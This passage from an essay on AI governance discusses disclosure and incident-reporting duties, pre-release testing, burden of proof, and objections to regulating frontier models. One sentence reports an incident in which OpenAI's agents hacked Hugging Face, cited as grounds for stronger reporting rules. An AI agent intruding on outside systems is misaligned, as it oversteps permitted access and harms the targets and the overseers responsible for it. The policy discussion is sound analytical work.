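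Governments could obtain evidence by requiring developers to disclose it. Casper and colleagues list fifteen goals for governments, most of them about documents. Developers could have to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, report on how people use the models after release, and say whether they have a procedure for shutting a model down. The public would see redacted versions of these documents, and the authorities would see the full ones. Courts could compare a developer's records with those of its peers, so a company that had skipped a test all its rivals ran would have to explain why. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) adds that reports would help governments notice the risks they are best placed to deal with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says researchers would benefit too.

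*Outside access* lets other people check what a company reports. To measure how easily someone could misuse a model, researchers often have to bypass its safeguards, which violates most developers' terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit. In 2024 about 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a *safe harbour*, a promise of legal protection for people who do this in good faith and report what they find.

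Britain has expert testers but has given them no legal right of access. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praised the AI Security Institute's work but pointed out that it relies on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee listed ten gaps in British arrangements, five of them mainly about evidence: access to models, independent verification of safety claims, evidence before release, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Others concern restrictive powers, such as the power to halt a deployment.

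Incident reports show what happens outside the laboratory. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements covered such events, whether they were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Reports of near misses are particularly valuable because people can learn from them before anyone is hurt.

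But the number of reports is hard to interpret, because it can rise when AI does more harm, when more people use it, or when a larger share of them report incidents. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) suggests treating press coverage of incidents as an early warning but not a complete measure of harm, since journalists cover some subjects much more than others.

Testing before release could produce evidence while a company can still withhold the model. Some developers now support making it compulsory. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the models that define the frontier and mandatory reporting of certain critical incidents. Microsoft argues that governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack, which is plausible for biological weapons.

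The most demanding rule places the *burden of proof* on the developer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the edition before the one by Bengio and colleagues cited so far, distinguishes frameworks that require precautions once new evidence of a risk appears from those that require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. A company that doesn't look for danger can carry on under the first kind of framework but not under the second. The evidence of safety might be a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

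It is difficult to decide what counts as "acceptably". Requiring a developer to rule out all harm would be as strict as Blackwelder's rule, but if the developer only had to submit a plausible document, almost any model would pass. A government therefore has to choose a standard before it assigns the burden of proof. The Commons committee put missing definitions of acceptable harm first on its list of gaps, and said that decisions about which risks to accept must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament. Testers' ability to estimate a risk gives them no special authority to decide how much of it other people should bear.

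### What the law requires

In February 2025 Casper and colleagues checked which of their fifteen goals seven jurisdictions had adopted. The EU had fully adopted nine and partly adopted another five. Britain and Canada had each fully adopted only one, a national institute to study AI safety. This table shows some of the duties in five of the jurisdictions at that time.

| | EU | China | South Korea | UK | US |
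|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal risk assessment | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Independent risk assessment | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Monitoring after release | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Incident reporting | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

None of the seven fully required an independent assessment, the duty that would do most to stop companies from marking their own work.

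California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a narrower law than the one Newsom had vetoed. It requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require developers to pass an outside test before release. In Europe, the Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November, two groups of advisers to the Commission stressed in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* that the Act still needs effective implementation and enforcement. Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety that month. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to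 pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to prevent harm.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though experts disagree about how likely extinction is. It argues that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so a state can't use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for ignoring a potentially irreversible harm. It combines this with the right to life in human rights law, which can oblige a state to protect people as well as not to kill them.

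Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the precautionary principle requires, and their conclusion depends heavily on the answer. If a court applied something like the Rio version, a state could probably comply by adopting cost-effective measures, such as testing and reporting duties, without halting AI development. Druzin and colleagues also rely on general agreement that the risk is "non-zero". Many far-fetched dangers would meet that standard, so the argument also needs a test of plausibility like Resnik's. With such a test, it makes a reasonable case that states must act, but it offers little help in choosing which measures to adopt.

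### Objections to compulsory evidence

Developers may object that these requirements are a burden. Casper and colleagues reply that documents are a much lighter burden than bans, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly committed to even the most demanding items, such as risk assessments and releasing models in stages. That reply is fair, and it also supports putting the commitments into law, since companies can drop voluntary ones. But waiting for a test can be a heavier burden than the paperwork. In the worked example, a company that withheld its model for a three-month test did hardly better than one that never tested. A compulsory test therefore needs to be quick, or the law should allow a limited release while the test runs.

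The rules may also favour large companies. A $5 million testing programme would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with sales of $10 billion, but 25% at one with sales of $20 million. Lawmakers can spare small companies by covering only models above some level of cost or computing power. Casper and colleagues admit that these are crude measures of danger, but they think a mistake does little harm if a company only has to fill in an unnecessary form. This defence is weaker for a duty that delays a release by months. Another risk is that large companies will shape the standards. Microsoft wants governments to build on industry's existing practices, though it says governments should keep authority over the requirements.

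Disclosure could also lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues accept this, but answer that the rules would be stricter because the evidence had persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. They are right, as long as policymakers weigh the evidence well.

Governments also worry about falling behind other countries. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026*, one speaker said that the United States fears losing ground to China, while Britain fears impeding growth. Such fears are a serious objection to a long pause by one country, but a weaker one to a reporting duty, which takes little time away from development. Governments could reduce the burden further by recognising one another's tests, as Microsoft proposes, so that developers wouldn't have to repeat them in every market.

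National reporting duties may not reach the companies that develop the most advanced models. The Commons committee notes that firms in the United States and China develop most of these models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Chinese developers increasingly publish their models for anyone to download. A British reporting law would produce little evidence about a model that a foreign company trained and published before any British official saw it.

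Finally, tests can become formalities. If a law required the weaker test from the worked example, companies would collect certificates that gave nobody a reason to change a decision. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) also describes *information capture*, in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. More disclosure could make this worse if the officials who receive the documents can't assess them. The Commission's advisers want Europe to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. Without that ability, most of the other duties would be much less useful.

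### Acting without probabilities

Even good rules won't produce all the evidence in time. *A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, which three researchers wrote with support from the Montreal research institute Mila, suggests relying less on predictions. According to the December post on the OECD's site, governments could make society less vulnerable, limit how far harm spreads and stay able to adapt as they learn more. In the post's example, people may know that AI can help with some hacking tasks but be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe cyberattacks will become. A hospital can still repair its software and keep offline copies of its records.

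Kapoor and colleagues argue for resilience partly because they think people and organisations change slowly. The Mila guide starts from the lack of reliable probabilities, so someone who expects very rapid progress in AI could also accept its reasoning. Measures that would be worth taking even if the danger were not real can be justified without estimating its probability.

Most measures do have a net cost, though, and budgets are limited. A government that spends its next billion on hospital software rather than vaccine research is implicitly judging which threat is more likely or more serious. The guide's approach lets people manage with rougher probabilities, but they still have to compare risks.

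To keep control of a technology, Collingridge similarly favoured introducing it in small steps, with flexible designs and mistakes that do little damage, so that people could learn and change course. This approach suits an AI system that its developer can withdraw, provided somebody has the authority to order the withdrawal. But the Commons committee found that Britain lacks powers to restrict or halt a deployment. The approach doesn't suit a model that anyone can download, because a government that wants to be able to change course has to act before publication, when it has the least evidence.
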